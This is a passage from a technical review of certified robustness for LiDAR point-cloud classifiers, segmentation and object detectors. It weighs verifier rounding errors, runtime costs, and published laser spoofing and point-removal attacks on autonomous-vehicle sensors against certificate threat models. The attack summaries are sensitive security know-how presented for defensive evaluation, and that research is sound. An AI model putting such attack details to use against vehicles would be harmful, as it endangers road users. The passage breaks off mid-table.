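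Rounding errors can also invalidate certificates from bound propagation. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for adversarial examples just inside the radii that a leading verifier had certified for a handwritten-digit classifier. They found them for up to 15% of the images when they measured distances in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and for fewer when they allowed for rounding in the distance itself. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not reliable, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations.

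Outward rounding in the verifier is not enough if the deployed network rounds differently. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a formally verified certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. He then altered a digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling this in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, rounding at that magnitude can erase small differences between classes. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false at the standard radius of 0.3. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision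 or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

Rounding is therefore a minor concern if the buyer trained the network normally, but a serious one if the weights come from a supplier the buyer doesn't trust. Murray's corrected check takes only milliseconds per input, but it covers plain layered networks, not point cloud models.

PointCert's certificate only involves counting votes, so rounding can't affect the formula. But the proof assumes that an untouched group always gets the same label, and a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the label when scores are close. Max pooling avoids this problem, unlike averaging, because taking a maximum involves no rounding. The hash can also vary, because software may print the single-precision value of 0.1 as "0.1" in one place and "0.10000000149" in another, and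 the two texts generally hash to different groups.

For an invariant network, the count of label changes under rotation should also include changes that occur when the points are reordered or the same cloud is run again. Any change shows that the program is not exactly invariant, but finding none doesn't prove that it is.

### Time per decision

A car that scans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each scan, or 2 milliseconds per object if it classifies 50 objects one after another. The table compares the computation needed for one decision. The last column gives it as a multiple of one ordinary pass over 1,024 points, calculated from the layer sizes of a PointNet without T-Nets.

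| Method | Network runs | Points processed | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, as in an invariant network | 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| PointCert, 400 groups from 10,000 points | 400 | 10,000 | about 11 |
| PointGuard, 10,000 sub-clouds of 16 points | 10,000 | 160,000 | about 200 |
| Smoothing over z-rotations, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 1,024,000 | 1,000 |

PointCert runs the model 400 times but processes each point only once, so it needs much less computation than 400 runs on the whole cloud. At the upper limit of 0.51 seconds per cloud that Zhang and colleagues give, the result for a single object would still arrive five scans late, and 50 objects processed in sequence would take about 25 seconds. Processing all 50 would require just under a trillion multiplications a second, which is within reach of a modern graphics processor, so a faster implementation seems possible. PointGuard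 would need about 15 trillion multiplications a second.

PointGuard can be made faster in two ways. The first is to draw fewer sub-clouds, which reduces the lead that can be proved. If the winner gets 85% of the votes and the runner-up gets the rest, the measured lead is 0.70. At the default error probability, the provable lead is about 0.67 with 10,000 samples and 0.58 with 1,000. Liu and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depends on the number of samples once it is large enough. The second way is to compute each point's features once and repeat only the pooling and the classification head, which reduces the work from about 200 passes to 46. This requires a point to have the same coordinates in every sub-cloud, so it cannot be used when each sub-cloud is normalised separately.

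Published times may cover only the prediction. With PointGuard and PointCert, the votes that produce the label also produce the certificate, so the proof takes almost no extra time. With 3DCertify, the label takes one pass through the network, but the proof takes about a minute. By then the car has received 600 newer scans. The proof covers a newer scan only if the object's points are the same apart from a rotation in the certified range, which is unlikely. An invariant network needs no proof at run time.

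## Whether point counts describe real attacks on LiDAR

A correctly implemented certificate protects a car only if its threat model includes what an attacker can do to the scan. PointGuard and PointCert certify against an attacker who can place a few points anywhere. Real attackers use lasers and physical objects, which can change thousands of points but can't place each one freely.

### What attackers have done to real sensors

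Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used a laser to add false points to the scans of a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning sensor with 16 beams. They tried to make a driving system detect a nonexistent obstacle about 5 m ahead. Simple patterns such as a fake wall failed, but optimised patterns succeeded about 75% of the time. They used a real sensor but simulated the resulting emergency stops.

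About 60 fake points were enough to make a detector report a nearby car, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Detectors learn to accept cars with few points because a car partly hidden behind another returns few, and they don't check whether anything stands in front. Sun and colleagues could add up to 200 points, which became the usual assumed limit. For example, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tests 10 to 200.

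That assumption soon became outdated. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, removed the real points across 45° of a sensor's view. When the sensor was on a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, they removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a 92.7% success rate. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, added over 6,000 points to VLP-16 scans, enough to form the shape of a complete car.

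Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the most realistic tests, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They attacked a car driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 m away and hid a pedestrian from its detector. In a separate test, the attack hid an inflatable car from a small self-driving vehicle, which hit it at 5 km/h. The attack also made the small vehicle stop for a nonexistent wall.

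| Study | Sensor | Test | Points changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (2019) | VLP-16 | Static | About 60 added |
| Sun and colleagues (2020) | VLP-16 | Static, up to 5 m | Up to 200 added |
| Cao and colleagues (2022) | VLP-16 | Up to 10 m; also moving at 5 km/h | About 4,000 removed |
| Sato and colleagues (2023) | VLP-16 | Static, up to 10 m | 6,131 to 7,950 added, or 6,621 removed |
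| Sato and colleagues (2025) | VLP-32c | Moving at 60 km/h | 248 to 1,016 added, depending on distance |
| Sato and colleagues (2025) | Livox Horizon | Moving at 60 km/h | 97% to 100% of a pedestrian's points removed at 20 to 70 m |

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that such attacks need precise aim and timing, which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle. The tests at 60 km/h weaken this objection, but they took place on a straight, flat private road, and the attackers knew the height of the sensor.

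Some newer sensors resist spoofing by randomly varying the timing of their pulses, so the attacker can't choose the distance at which a false point appears. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which rejects echoes that don't match the pattern of the sensor's own pulses. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop sensors from interfering with each other, not for security.

In the 2023 tests, the attackers could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. They changed 19,182 points on the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, but the points appeared at random distances. On the Hesai XT32, which has fingerprinting, they changed 113 points. Sato and colleagues also simulated the effect of random timing on five detectors trained on KITTI. The average success rate of fake cars fell from 80–100% to 16–34%. A detector trained on the nuScenes dataset still detected every fake car.

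Random timing doesn't prevent removal, because a real point is lost wherever its false replacement lands. Fingerprinting helped more until the 2025 study, in which the attackers removed 96% of the XT32's points within a 20° range. Results from a moving car with the Hesai AT128, which also uses fingerprinting, are harder to interpret because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. At 60 km/h and a distance of 20 to 30 m, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack. A more complex fingerprint would need more laser power, which is limited by eye safety.

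An attacker can also use an object instead of a laser. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu and colleagues designed one that hides a car when placed on its roof. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) gives its success rate as 80%. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the tests used only CAD models and simulated LiDAR. *LiDAttack* (2024) tested printed objects next to real targets, indoors and outdoors. The attack's success rate fell as the target came closer and returned more points.

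### How many points an object has

A LiDAR's rays spread out, so the number that hit an object falls with the square of its distance. If neighbouring shots are Δθ degrees apart and neighbouring beams Δφ degrees apart, a surface of width w and height h that faces the sensor at distance d returns about

N = 57.3² · wh / (d² · Δθ · Δφ)

points. KITTI's scanner has 64 beams about 0.4° apart and fires about every 0.17°. For the back of a car, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, the formula gives about 2,000 points at 8 m, which agrees with the figure for a real car above. The next table also covers a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall. It compares the calculated number of points with the most added points that PointCert could certify, assuming groups of 25 points and a unanimous vote.

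| Distance | Car: points | Car: certified additions | Pedestrian: points | Pedestrian: certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,300 | 26 | 410 | 8 |
| 20 m | 330 | 6 | 100 | 2 |
| 40 m | 80 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| 60 m | 36 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

These figures are optimistic because glass and dark paint return fewer points and people don't fill a rectangle. The VLP-16 would record about a sixth as many points.

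A car at 26 m or a pedestrian at 14 m has about 200 points. Dividing them into groups of 25 gives eight votes. If all eight are for "car", the lead is eight. Each added point can reduce the lead by two, so PointCert certifies four added points if "car" wins ties and three if it doesn't. For modified points, the limits are two and one, respectively. A single dissenting vote reduces the lead to six and the certificate to at most three added points.

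PointGuard does slightly better with sub-clouds of 25 points, where it could certify up to five added or modified points, or about 38 deleted ones. Even the 2019 attack, which used 60 points, far exceeds the limit for additions.

A sensor with more beams wouldn't bring real attacks within the certified limits, because a laser attack changes a share of the rays rather than a fixed number. On the VLP-16, Sato and colleagues replaced over 90% of the points across an angle of more than 80° in most of their tests. PointCert with groups of 25 points can certify against the addition or deletion of at most 2% of a cloud's points, however dense the cloud is.

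No certificate for a classifier can solve the problem of point removal. In the tests at 60 km/h, the attackers apparently had to remove at least 95% of the pedestrian's points to hide the person completely. If a pedestrian has 200 points, that leaves at most ten, which may no longer resemble a person. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) tries to recover the scene from the sensor's raw signal, because the attacked cloud is nearly random noise.

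### Where false points can appear

A laser attack can change the distance that the sensor measures along a ray, but not the direction of the ray. With the sensor at the origin, a point x can therefore move only to

x′ = x + δ · x/‖x‖,

where δ is the change in distance. The attacker chooses one number per ray, while a count-based certificate allows any three coordinates. Each ray also normally gives one point, so the attacker can't pile up a hundred points on one spot of a car's roof.

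Control over δ is also imperfect. On the VLP-16, the error had a standard deviation of about 10 cm for each point within a scan and about 35 cm for the whole pattern from one scan to the next. PointCert's worst case requires an attacker who can set the last digits of the coordinates precisely enough that every added point joins a different group. With errors of 10 cm, the group each point joins is practically random. If four points are assigned at random to eight groups, they all land in different groups only 41% of the time.

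This helps very little against a larger attack, because with 60 added points, the chance that a particular group receives none is about 1 in 3,000. The certificate allows for points in places a real attacker couldn't put them, but it covers far fewer points than a real attacker can add.

Physical changes also come in clusters. An object 70 cm wide and 50 cm high, held next to a car at 20 m, returns about 40 points to a scanner like KITTI's, all in one small region, and leaves the rest of the car untouched. A count-based certificate treats these the same as 40 changes scattered over the whole car, and it can cover only six. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) distinguishes attacks that hide an object by changing a few points from those that change the whole wedge of space in which the sensor sees it, and describes the second kind as more powerful.

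Real attacks also last for many scans. In an outdoor test with the XT32, Sato and colleagues kept a parked car hidden for 15 seconds with a success rate of 98%. Repetition alone doesn't invalidate the certificates, because each scan gets its own proof. If the proof for each scan covers four added points, it still holds when the attacker adds four points every time. But an attack that exceeds the limit can do so in scan after scan, so a tracker that combines several scans can't rely on the next one being clean. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks over time, assumes thousands of false points per scan.

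### Turning a real object

Rotation certificates also don't match real LiDAR scans well, because they cover rotations of a fixed set of points, while a LiDAR records only the surfaces that face it. If a car turns by 90°, its back disappears from view and its side appears.

At 26 m, the back of the car returns about 190 points and the 4.5 m long side returns about 480. The two scans share no part of the car's surface, so even an exactly rotation-invariant network may give them different labels.

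At intermediate headings, the sensor receives points from both the back and the side of the car, in proportions that vary with the angle. When the car has turned by 10°, the sensor receives about 190 points from the back and 84 from the side. At 80°, it receives 34 from the back and 475 from the side.

Even a turn of a few degrees produces new points, because the rays hit the surface in different places. At 26 m, neighbouring rays land almost 8 cm apart, so a new point may be 4 cm to the side of the nearest old one after rotation. The back of the car fits in a sphere of radius 1.2 m, so 4 cm is a shift of about 0.03 in a normalised cloud. The bound propagation experiments by Lorenz and colleagues covered shifts of 0.01.

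Rotation invariance does cover rotation about the sensor. If the car carrying the sensor turns, a parked car ahead moves to one side of the view, but the sensor still scans the same surfaces, with small differences in where the rays land. The same applies if someone mounts the sensor at an angle.

Bound propagation could in principle cover a real turn, though no verifier appears to do this yet. While a ray with direction u stays on one flat face, its measured distance is c/(n·u), where n is the face's normal and c is the distance from the sensor to the face's plane. Both n and c change smoothly with the car's heading, so Taylor's theorem gives linear bounds, as it does for a rotating point. The verifier would have to split the range of angles wherever a ray moves from one face to another. It would also need a complete model of the object, so it could test a classifier on CAD models before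 use but couldn't certify a scan taken on the road.

### Threat models that use the structure of a scan

Some work already accounts for the structure of attacks. *Provable Defense against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (Denipitiyage et al., 2021) proposes a certified defence against clustered points. Zhang and colleagues cite it, but PointCert's guarantee does not depend on where the altered points lie.

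Laser attacks can't change a ray's direction, so PointCert could hash each point's beam number and firing angle instead of its coordinates. A point that moves along its ray would then stay in the same group and affect one group instead of two. This would double the limit for modified points, from two to four in the example with 200 points, but four is still small. The change appears to be unpublished.

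For clusters, the groups could be vertical strips of the sensor's view. A car at 10 m is about 10° wide, which gives ten strips of 1°. Changes within a window 3° wide affect at most four strips, however many points they involve, so a unanimous vote would still end 6 to 4 at worst. The strips also account for the points that an object hides, because those points lie in the same directions as the object. Certified defences against stickers on images use the same idea. With 1° strips, the base classifier would have to recognise a car from a slice about 17 cm wide.

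A 3° window is about half a metre wide at 10 m, so strips could help against a small object beside the car. They wouldn't stop laser attacks, because the 2019 attack covered 8°, which can touch nine strips, and later ones covered the whole car.

Attacks that use physical objects need a different description from a point count. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) starts from a mesh and its position and computes where the sensor's rays hit it. The possible attacks are then the scans of all meshes that someone could build. This is close to the real threat, but a robustness proof would have to cover every such mesh, and the paper notes that it is difficult to check with a program whether a mesh is physically feasible.

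Other defences look for violations of physics but have no proof of robustness. CARLO, by Sun and colleagues, uses occlusion. A solid car blocks LiDAR rays, so if many rays pass through a detected car and hit something farther away, the car is probably fake. CARLO reduced the attack's success rate from around 80% to 5.5%, but the test assumed at most 200 false points. Sato and colleagues warn that such defences may fail now that attackers can fake a car with as many points as a real one. The removal attack by Cao and colleagues also got past CARLO.

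Cao and colleagues propose two checks against removal attacks. The first, which looks for false shadows, detected 91.2% of attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of normal cases. The second, which uses the horizontal angles of the points, detected all attacks and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of cases. If these rates apply to single scans, a car taking ten scans a second would get almost two false alarms a second from the first check and one about every eight minutes from the second.

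Inconsistency over time can also reveal a fake object. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports that its method detected over 98% of fake vehicles that appeared in a single scan, but far fewer fake pedestrians and cyclists. A fake that stays for many scans should be harder to detect, although the attacker's errors may still reveal it. For example, a fake parked car that shifts by 35 cm in a tenth of a second appears to be moving at about 13 km/h.

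In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attack a vehicle's estimate of its own position with false points that change from scan to scan. Their defence compares this estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't affect.

### What a point count is still good for

The strongest argument for count-based certificates is that they don't depend on how an attack works. Published laser attacks went from about 60 points to over 6,000 in four years, which invalidated the assumption behind defences that relied on the old limit. A certificate for four added points stays correct when new attacks appear. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), for instance, manipulates a sensor with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser, and a count-based certificate would cover that attack too if it altered few enough points.

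Raindrops, dust and stray reflections can add or remove a few scattered points, and a point count describes such small disturbances well.

Sensors with built-in protection can also limit an attack to roughly the number of points that the certificates cover. In the 2023 test, the attack on the XT32 changed 2.1% of the points within its reach, or about four in an object of 200. Four points is PointCert's limit for deletions and is well within PointGuard's. The 2025 attack on the same sensor removed 96% of the points, so a buyer can't rely on this protection. A stronger fingerprint could restore it.

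An attacker can realistically place points anywhere if they control the sensor's data instead of the light it receives. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* studies malware inside the sensor, which can place points without following the geometry of the laser rays. Such an attacker could also alter every point, but small changes would be harder to notice.

This suggests combining certificates with checks for occlusion and consistency. The checks can look for the traces that large attacks leave, such as an empty region or a cloud of random points. The certificate covers small changes that leave too little trace for the checks to detect. This combination would give a complete guarantee only if the checks provably caught every attack larger than the certified perturbation size, and no published check has such a proof.

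## Extending certificates to segmentation and object detection

Most of the proofs for classifiers carry over to segmentation, where each point has its own label and can have its own certificate. Object detection is harder because a box has no fixed label and the number of boxes can change.

### One certificate per point

A segmentation network f takes a cloud P of N points and returns a label for each point. Certifying point i means proving that its label fᵢ(P′) equals fᵢ(P) for every altered cloud P′ in the threat model. The certified accuracy per point is the share of points whose label is both correct and certified.

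A single certificate for the whole list of labels would rarely succeed. Suppose each of 2,048 points keeps its usual label in 99% of noisy copies, independently of the others. All 2,048 points keep their usual labels in only about one copy in a billion, so no complete list gets a majority. Real errors tend to occur together, which makes the problem less extreme, but a few unstable points are still enough to prevent a certificate.

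Separate certificates avoid this, but their errors accumulate. If each one may be wrong with probability 0.1%, an object with 2,048 points has about two wrong certificates on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the probability of any error to at most 0.1% by limiting each point's error probability to 0.001/2,048, or about 5 in 10 million. The correction works even though the points share the same noisy copies, because the probability of any error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent.

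Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, make this practical by letting the model abstain on individual points. They add normally distributed noise to the coordinates and label a point only if its most frequent label has a vote share above a threshold τ. By the usual smoothing argument, this label stays the most frequent for every total displacement up to

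R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

All labelled points share this radius, so an unstable point loses its own label without affecting the others. The certifier also no longer has to estimate each vote share precisely, only to show that it is above τ. With 1,000 copies and τ = 0.75, a point needs about 793 votes without any correction and about 816 with a Bonferroni correction.

Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which is never stricter than Bonferroni. It sorts the points by p-value, the probability of seeing at least the observed number of votes if the true share were only τ. The smallest p-value must be at most α/N, the next at most α/(N − 1), and so on until one fails. For example, with α = 0.05 and four points whose p-values are 0.001, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.2, Bonferroni compares each p-value with 0.0125 and accepts one point, while Holm compares them in order with 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 and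 accepts three. On real objects, the two corrections differed by at most 0.43 percentage points of certified accuracy.

### What the threshold does not guarantee

Fischer and colleagues' theorem states that the model's output on a labelled point stays the same under any displacement up to R. This is slightly too strong, because the proof shows only that the label's share stays above one half, and the model abstains unless the share exceeds τ. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. A point whose label has a 76% share gets that label, but a displacement of 0.1 can reduce the share to 62%, and the model then abstains.

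An attacker within the radius therefore can't replace a certified label with a wrong one but may be able to erase it. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats the stronger statement for images. Erased labels matter for a car, which may miss a pedestrian whose points have all lost their labels. The remedy is to use τ only when issuing certificates and to output the most frequent label in operation.

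### Results on object parts

Fischer and colleagues tested PointNet++ on 100 ShapeNet objects with 2,048 points each and 50 possible part labels. An ordinary network labelled about 90% of the points correctly. The table shows networks trained with noise of σ = 0.25, which without smoothing reached 81% from coordinates alone and 86% with surface normals added.

| τ | Certified total displacement | Coordinates: certified accuracy | Coordinates: abstained | With normals: certified accuracy | With normals: abstained |
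|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 52% | 44% | 71% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% | 39% | 60% |

The coordinate columns are a safer guide than the results with normals, which look much better but assume an attacker who moves points without changing their normals. Fischer and colleagues added noise only to the positions. If a program estimates the normals from neighbouring points, as it must for a LiDAR scan, moving the points also changes the normals, and the certificate no longer applies.

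If all 2,048 points move equally, a total displacement of 0.17 shifts each one by less than 0.004, but a single point can move the whole 0.17, perhaps from the handle of a mug to its body. The certificate then guarantees that the point keeps the label "handle", which is no longer correct. Fischer and colleagues say this change of meaning is why point clouds need more samples than images and lose more accuracy.

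The higher thresholds take a lot of computation. At τ = 0.99, 1,000 copies could not certify any point, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, and the correction requires 5 in 10 million. Fischer and colleagues therefore used 10,000 copies for the last two rows, which took about 500 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for 1,000.

### Parts of a rotating object

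Rotation certificates are the easiest to extend to segmentation. If a network computes every point's label from rotation-invariant features, no rotation changes any label, and no statistical correction is needed. With a vote over uniformly random rotations, rotating the input also leaves every point's exact vote shares unchanged.

Bound propagation can also certify segmentation, by checking at each point that the correct label keeps the highest score. On ShapeNet parts, Lorenz and colleagues report a certified ratio of about 96.5% for z-rotations of ±5° with 3DCertify. Chu and colleagues report certified accuracies for TPC of 87.8% at ±5° and 70.8% at ±180°. The certified ratio counts only points that the network labels correctly, so if it labelled 90% of points correctly, 96.5% would correspond to a certified accuracy of about 87%, close to TPC's at ±5°. TPC's advantage is that it covers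 the full circle, as it does for classification.

Fischer and colleagues also smoothed over three random rotation angles. With a network not trained on rotations, they report 69% certified accuracy for a radius of about 5° and 61% for about 10°. Like the proof for 3DeformRS, theirs adds the attacker's angles to the random ones, which is not valid for rotations about several axes. The proof does hold if the object turns only about the axis of the first random rotation applied. This fits Chu and colleagues' description of the method as covering only rotations about a fixed axis.

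### Points that appear or disappear

When an attacker adds or deletes points, the original and attacked clouds no longer have the same list of labels. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu et al., 2024) certifies only the points that are in both clouds and assumes the worst about the rest. If 800 of 1,000 points have correct, certified labels and the attacker may change 50 points, at least 750 points are certain to keep their correct labels.

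- Addition: all 50 new points may get wrong labels, so the guaranteed accuracy is 800/1,050, or 76.2%.
- Deletion: all 50 deleted points may have been certified ones, which leaves 750/950, or 78.9%.
- Modification: a moved point counts as one deletion and one addition, which leaves 750/1,000, or 75%.

Wang and colleagues give the rules for addition and deletion. Their rule for modification makes no deduction. This is right for images, because a pixel stays in place and still needs a label after its colour changes, but modifying a 3D point moves it.

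PointGuard's vote needs a further change before it can label individual points, because a random sub-cloud of 16 points contains any given one of 2,048 points less than 1% of the time. The base network would have to receive the position of the point being labeled as a separate input alongside the sub-cloud. PointGuard's proof would then apply to each point the attacker has not modified.

These guarantees can understate robustness because each point is certified as if the attacker targeted only that point, while a single attack may not be able to change all the labels at once. Collective certificates, which Schuchardt and colleagues introduced in 2021, account for this limit to give stronger guarantees when each output depends only on nearby inputs. Fischer and colleagues note that modern segmentation networks commonly use information from the whole input, which limits the gain.

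### Why detection is harder

A detector's output differs from a class label in several ways that affect a proof:

- Boxes are continuous. Even harmless noise moves a box by a centimetre, so a certificate has to limit the movement instead of ruling it out. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.
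- The number of boxes varies. If a detector misses the first of three cars, the second car takes its place in the list.
- Detectors suppress overlapping boxes. They often propose several boxes for one car and keep the one with the highest score. If two boxes score 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change can reverse the order, and the output jumps from one box to the other.

The background causes another problem for votes over sub-clouds. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, of which 80 belong to a distant car. A random sub-cloud must contain 12,500 points, an eighth of the scan, to include ten of the car's points on average. Six modified points anywhere in the scene would then affect more than half of the sub-clouds, so PointGuard could certify at most five, even with a unanimous vote.

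Cutting out each object and classifying it separately avoids the background, but an attacker can also target the cropping step. For example, if a program groups points less than 0.5 m apart and a pedestrian stands 0.8 m from a wall, a single added point halfway between them joins the two groups. The classifier then receives the pedestrian together with hundreds of points from the wall so, as with normalisation, a certificate for the crop alone doesn't cover the attack. If the program doesn't propose a crop for an object, the certified classifier never runs on it.

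### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, certify the coordinates of bounding boxes. They run the detector on many noisy copies of the input and take the median of each coordinate. The certificate doesn't depend on the detector's internals, so the step that removes overlapping boxes needs no separate proof.

Suppose an attacker may change the input by a total of ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The median after the attack then lies between two percentiles of the values before it, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). For ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Here are eleven sorted values for the distance to the rear edge of a car, in metres, treated as the exact distribution:

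3.9, 4.3, 4.4, 4.4, 4.5, **4.5**, 4.5, 4.6, 4.6, 4.7, 9.0

The median is 4.5 m. The 16th percentile is the second value, 4.3 m, and the 84th is the tenth, 4.7 m, so no attack of size σ can move the median outside that range.

The proof turns the number into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the distance is at most 4.7 m. The answer is yes for at least 84% of the copies. By the smoothing theorem, an attack of size σ cannot lower this share below 50%. At least half of the values are therefore still at most 4.7 m, so the median is too. The lower limit follows in the same way.

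The mean would give a much weaker guarantee. The single value of 9.0 m raises it to 4.85 m, and the mean's certificate depends on the full range of distances the detector can report. If that range is 0 to 80 m, the mean after the attack is only guaranteed to lie between about 0.4 and 23 m.

Limits on how far each edge of a predicted box can move give a lower limit on the IoU. For example, take a car 2 m wide and 4 m long, seen from above, whose predicted box is correct before the attack. If each edge can move by at most 0.2 m, the worst case is that every edge moves inwards, and the IoU is (1.6 × 3.6)/(2 × 4) = 0.72. If each edge can move by 0.4 m, the lowest IoU is 0.48, below the commonly required 0.5.

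To compare boxes across noisy copies, Chiang and colleagues sort them by position and divide them into separate lists by label and image region, so a missed car affects only the list for its own label and region. This helps, but the results are still weak. On photographs from the COCO dataset, with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, smoothing lowered the detector's average precision (a score that combines missed objects and false alarms) from 48.7% to about 32%, and the certified average precision was only 4.2%.

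The true robustness is probably higher, since an attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%. That attack used just 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noise samples, so a stronger one might have a larger effect. Either way, a guarantee of 4.2% is too low for practical use, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Certifying a detector against a turning or moving car

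*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies median smoothing to detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. The threat model covers a car ahead that turns by up to 30° either way or stands 10 to 15 m away. *COMMIT* certifies that the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 and that the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

The certifier divides the range into small steps of 0.1° or 0.01 m. At each step, it adds noise to the image and the point cloud and computes a low percentile of the detector's confidence. With M for the largest distance between an input and the nearest one on the grid, the percentile that replaces the median is

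Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)),

where x stands for the image and p for the point cloud. Each sensor's distance thus counts in units of its own noise. If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the root is 1 and the certifier uses the 16th percentile. The lowest such value over all steps is the guaranteed confidence for the whole range.

This method needs only the image and the point cloud for each pose, not a formula for how they change. It can therefore cover surfaces that come into view as a car turns, which certificates for rotating a fixed set of points can't do. But it assumes that within each step the input changes most at the ends. A laser ray that moves off the car's edge and back within one step would violate this assumption. Huang and colleagues support it with tests but don't prove it.

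They used the CARLA driving simulator, with 62 scenarios for each kind of change. The table gives the certified shares for the full ranges.

| Detector | Sensors | ±30°: car reported | ±30°: box accurate | 10–15 m: car reported | 10–15 m: box accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
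| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for SECOND are a direct certificate for a detector that uses only LiDAR, and they are less bad than they look in the table. For rotations up to ±20°, its bounding box was certified as accurate in all 62 scenarios, but its confidence fell below 0.8 at some angle in every scenario, even within ±10°. These drops occurred in ordinary tests of the smoothed detector, so the proof did not cause them. A lower confidence threshold might change the result considerably.

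Huang and colleagues highlight 100% certified detection and 53.2% certified box accuracy under rotation, but these figures come from different detectors. A car needs both at once. For CLOCs, the share of scenarios with both could be anywhere from 3% to 50% under rotation, and for the other three detectors it is zero. They also conclude that combining sensors makes detectors more robust. The CLOCs results support this for box accuracy, but FocalsConv did worse than the camera alone under changes of distance.

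The evidence is also narrow. The scenarios come from 15 places in one simulated town, which also supplied the training data. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% for TPC. One rotation certificate takes 600,000 runs of the detector and needs the car in every pose, which a scan on the road can't provide.

### Limited changes to each sensor

Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who can arbitrarily change up to r₁ pixels in the camera image and r₂ pixels in a depth image from LiDAR. Their method, MMCert, extends PointGuard's vote by drawing a random sample from each sensor separately. A combined sample is unaltered only if it contains no changed pixels from either sensor, so the fraction of unaltered combined samples is the product of the two sensors' fractions. With a single sensor, the certification condition is the same as PointGuard's.

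MMCert was tested on KITTI Road, where a network marks the free road surface, with 231 images for training and 58 for testing. Each image has 465,750 pixels, and each subsample keeps 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. MMCert certified more than an older method that samples from both sensors together, at every tested ratio of r₁ to r₂.

The settings limit what MMCert can certify, however good the network is. Wang and colleagues use 100 samples and correct for all 465,750 pixels. Even if all 100 votes agree on every pixel, the certificates reach at most:

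- 17 altered pixels in each image, if the attacker changes both equally;
- 19 in the camera image, if the depth image is untouched;
- 174 in the depth image, if the camera image is untouched.

(The printed formula for the runner-up's upper limit is off by one vote and would give a label with no votes a limit of zero. These figures use the correct limit.)

The uneven sampling makes the depth image about nine times more tolerant, which is sensible if LiDAR is easier to attack. But 174 pixels are less than 0.04% of the image, and laser attacks have changed thousands of LiDAR points. If a program fills the gaps between LiDAR points to produce the depth image, a single altered point may also change a patch of pixels. More samples would raise the limits, but only to about 31 pixels in each image when the attacker changes both equally.

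### Hidden objects and invented ones

A car can fail by missing a real pedestrian or by braking for one that doesn't exist. To rule out the first error, a certificate has to show that one known object keeps its bounding box, whereas ruling out the second requires showing that no box appears anywhere in the empty part of the scene.

| Certificate | Real object hidden | False object invented |
|---|---|---|
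| Vote over sub-clouds of a crop | Covered only if the detector still supplies the right crop | Not covered |
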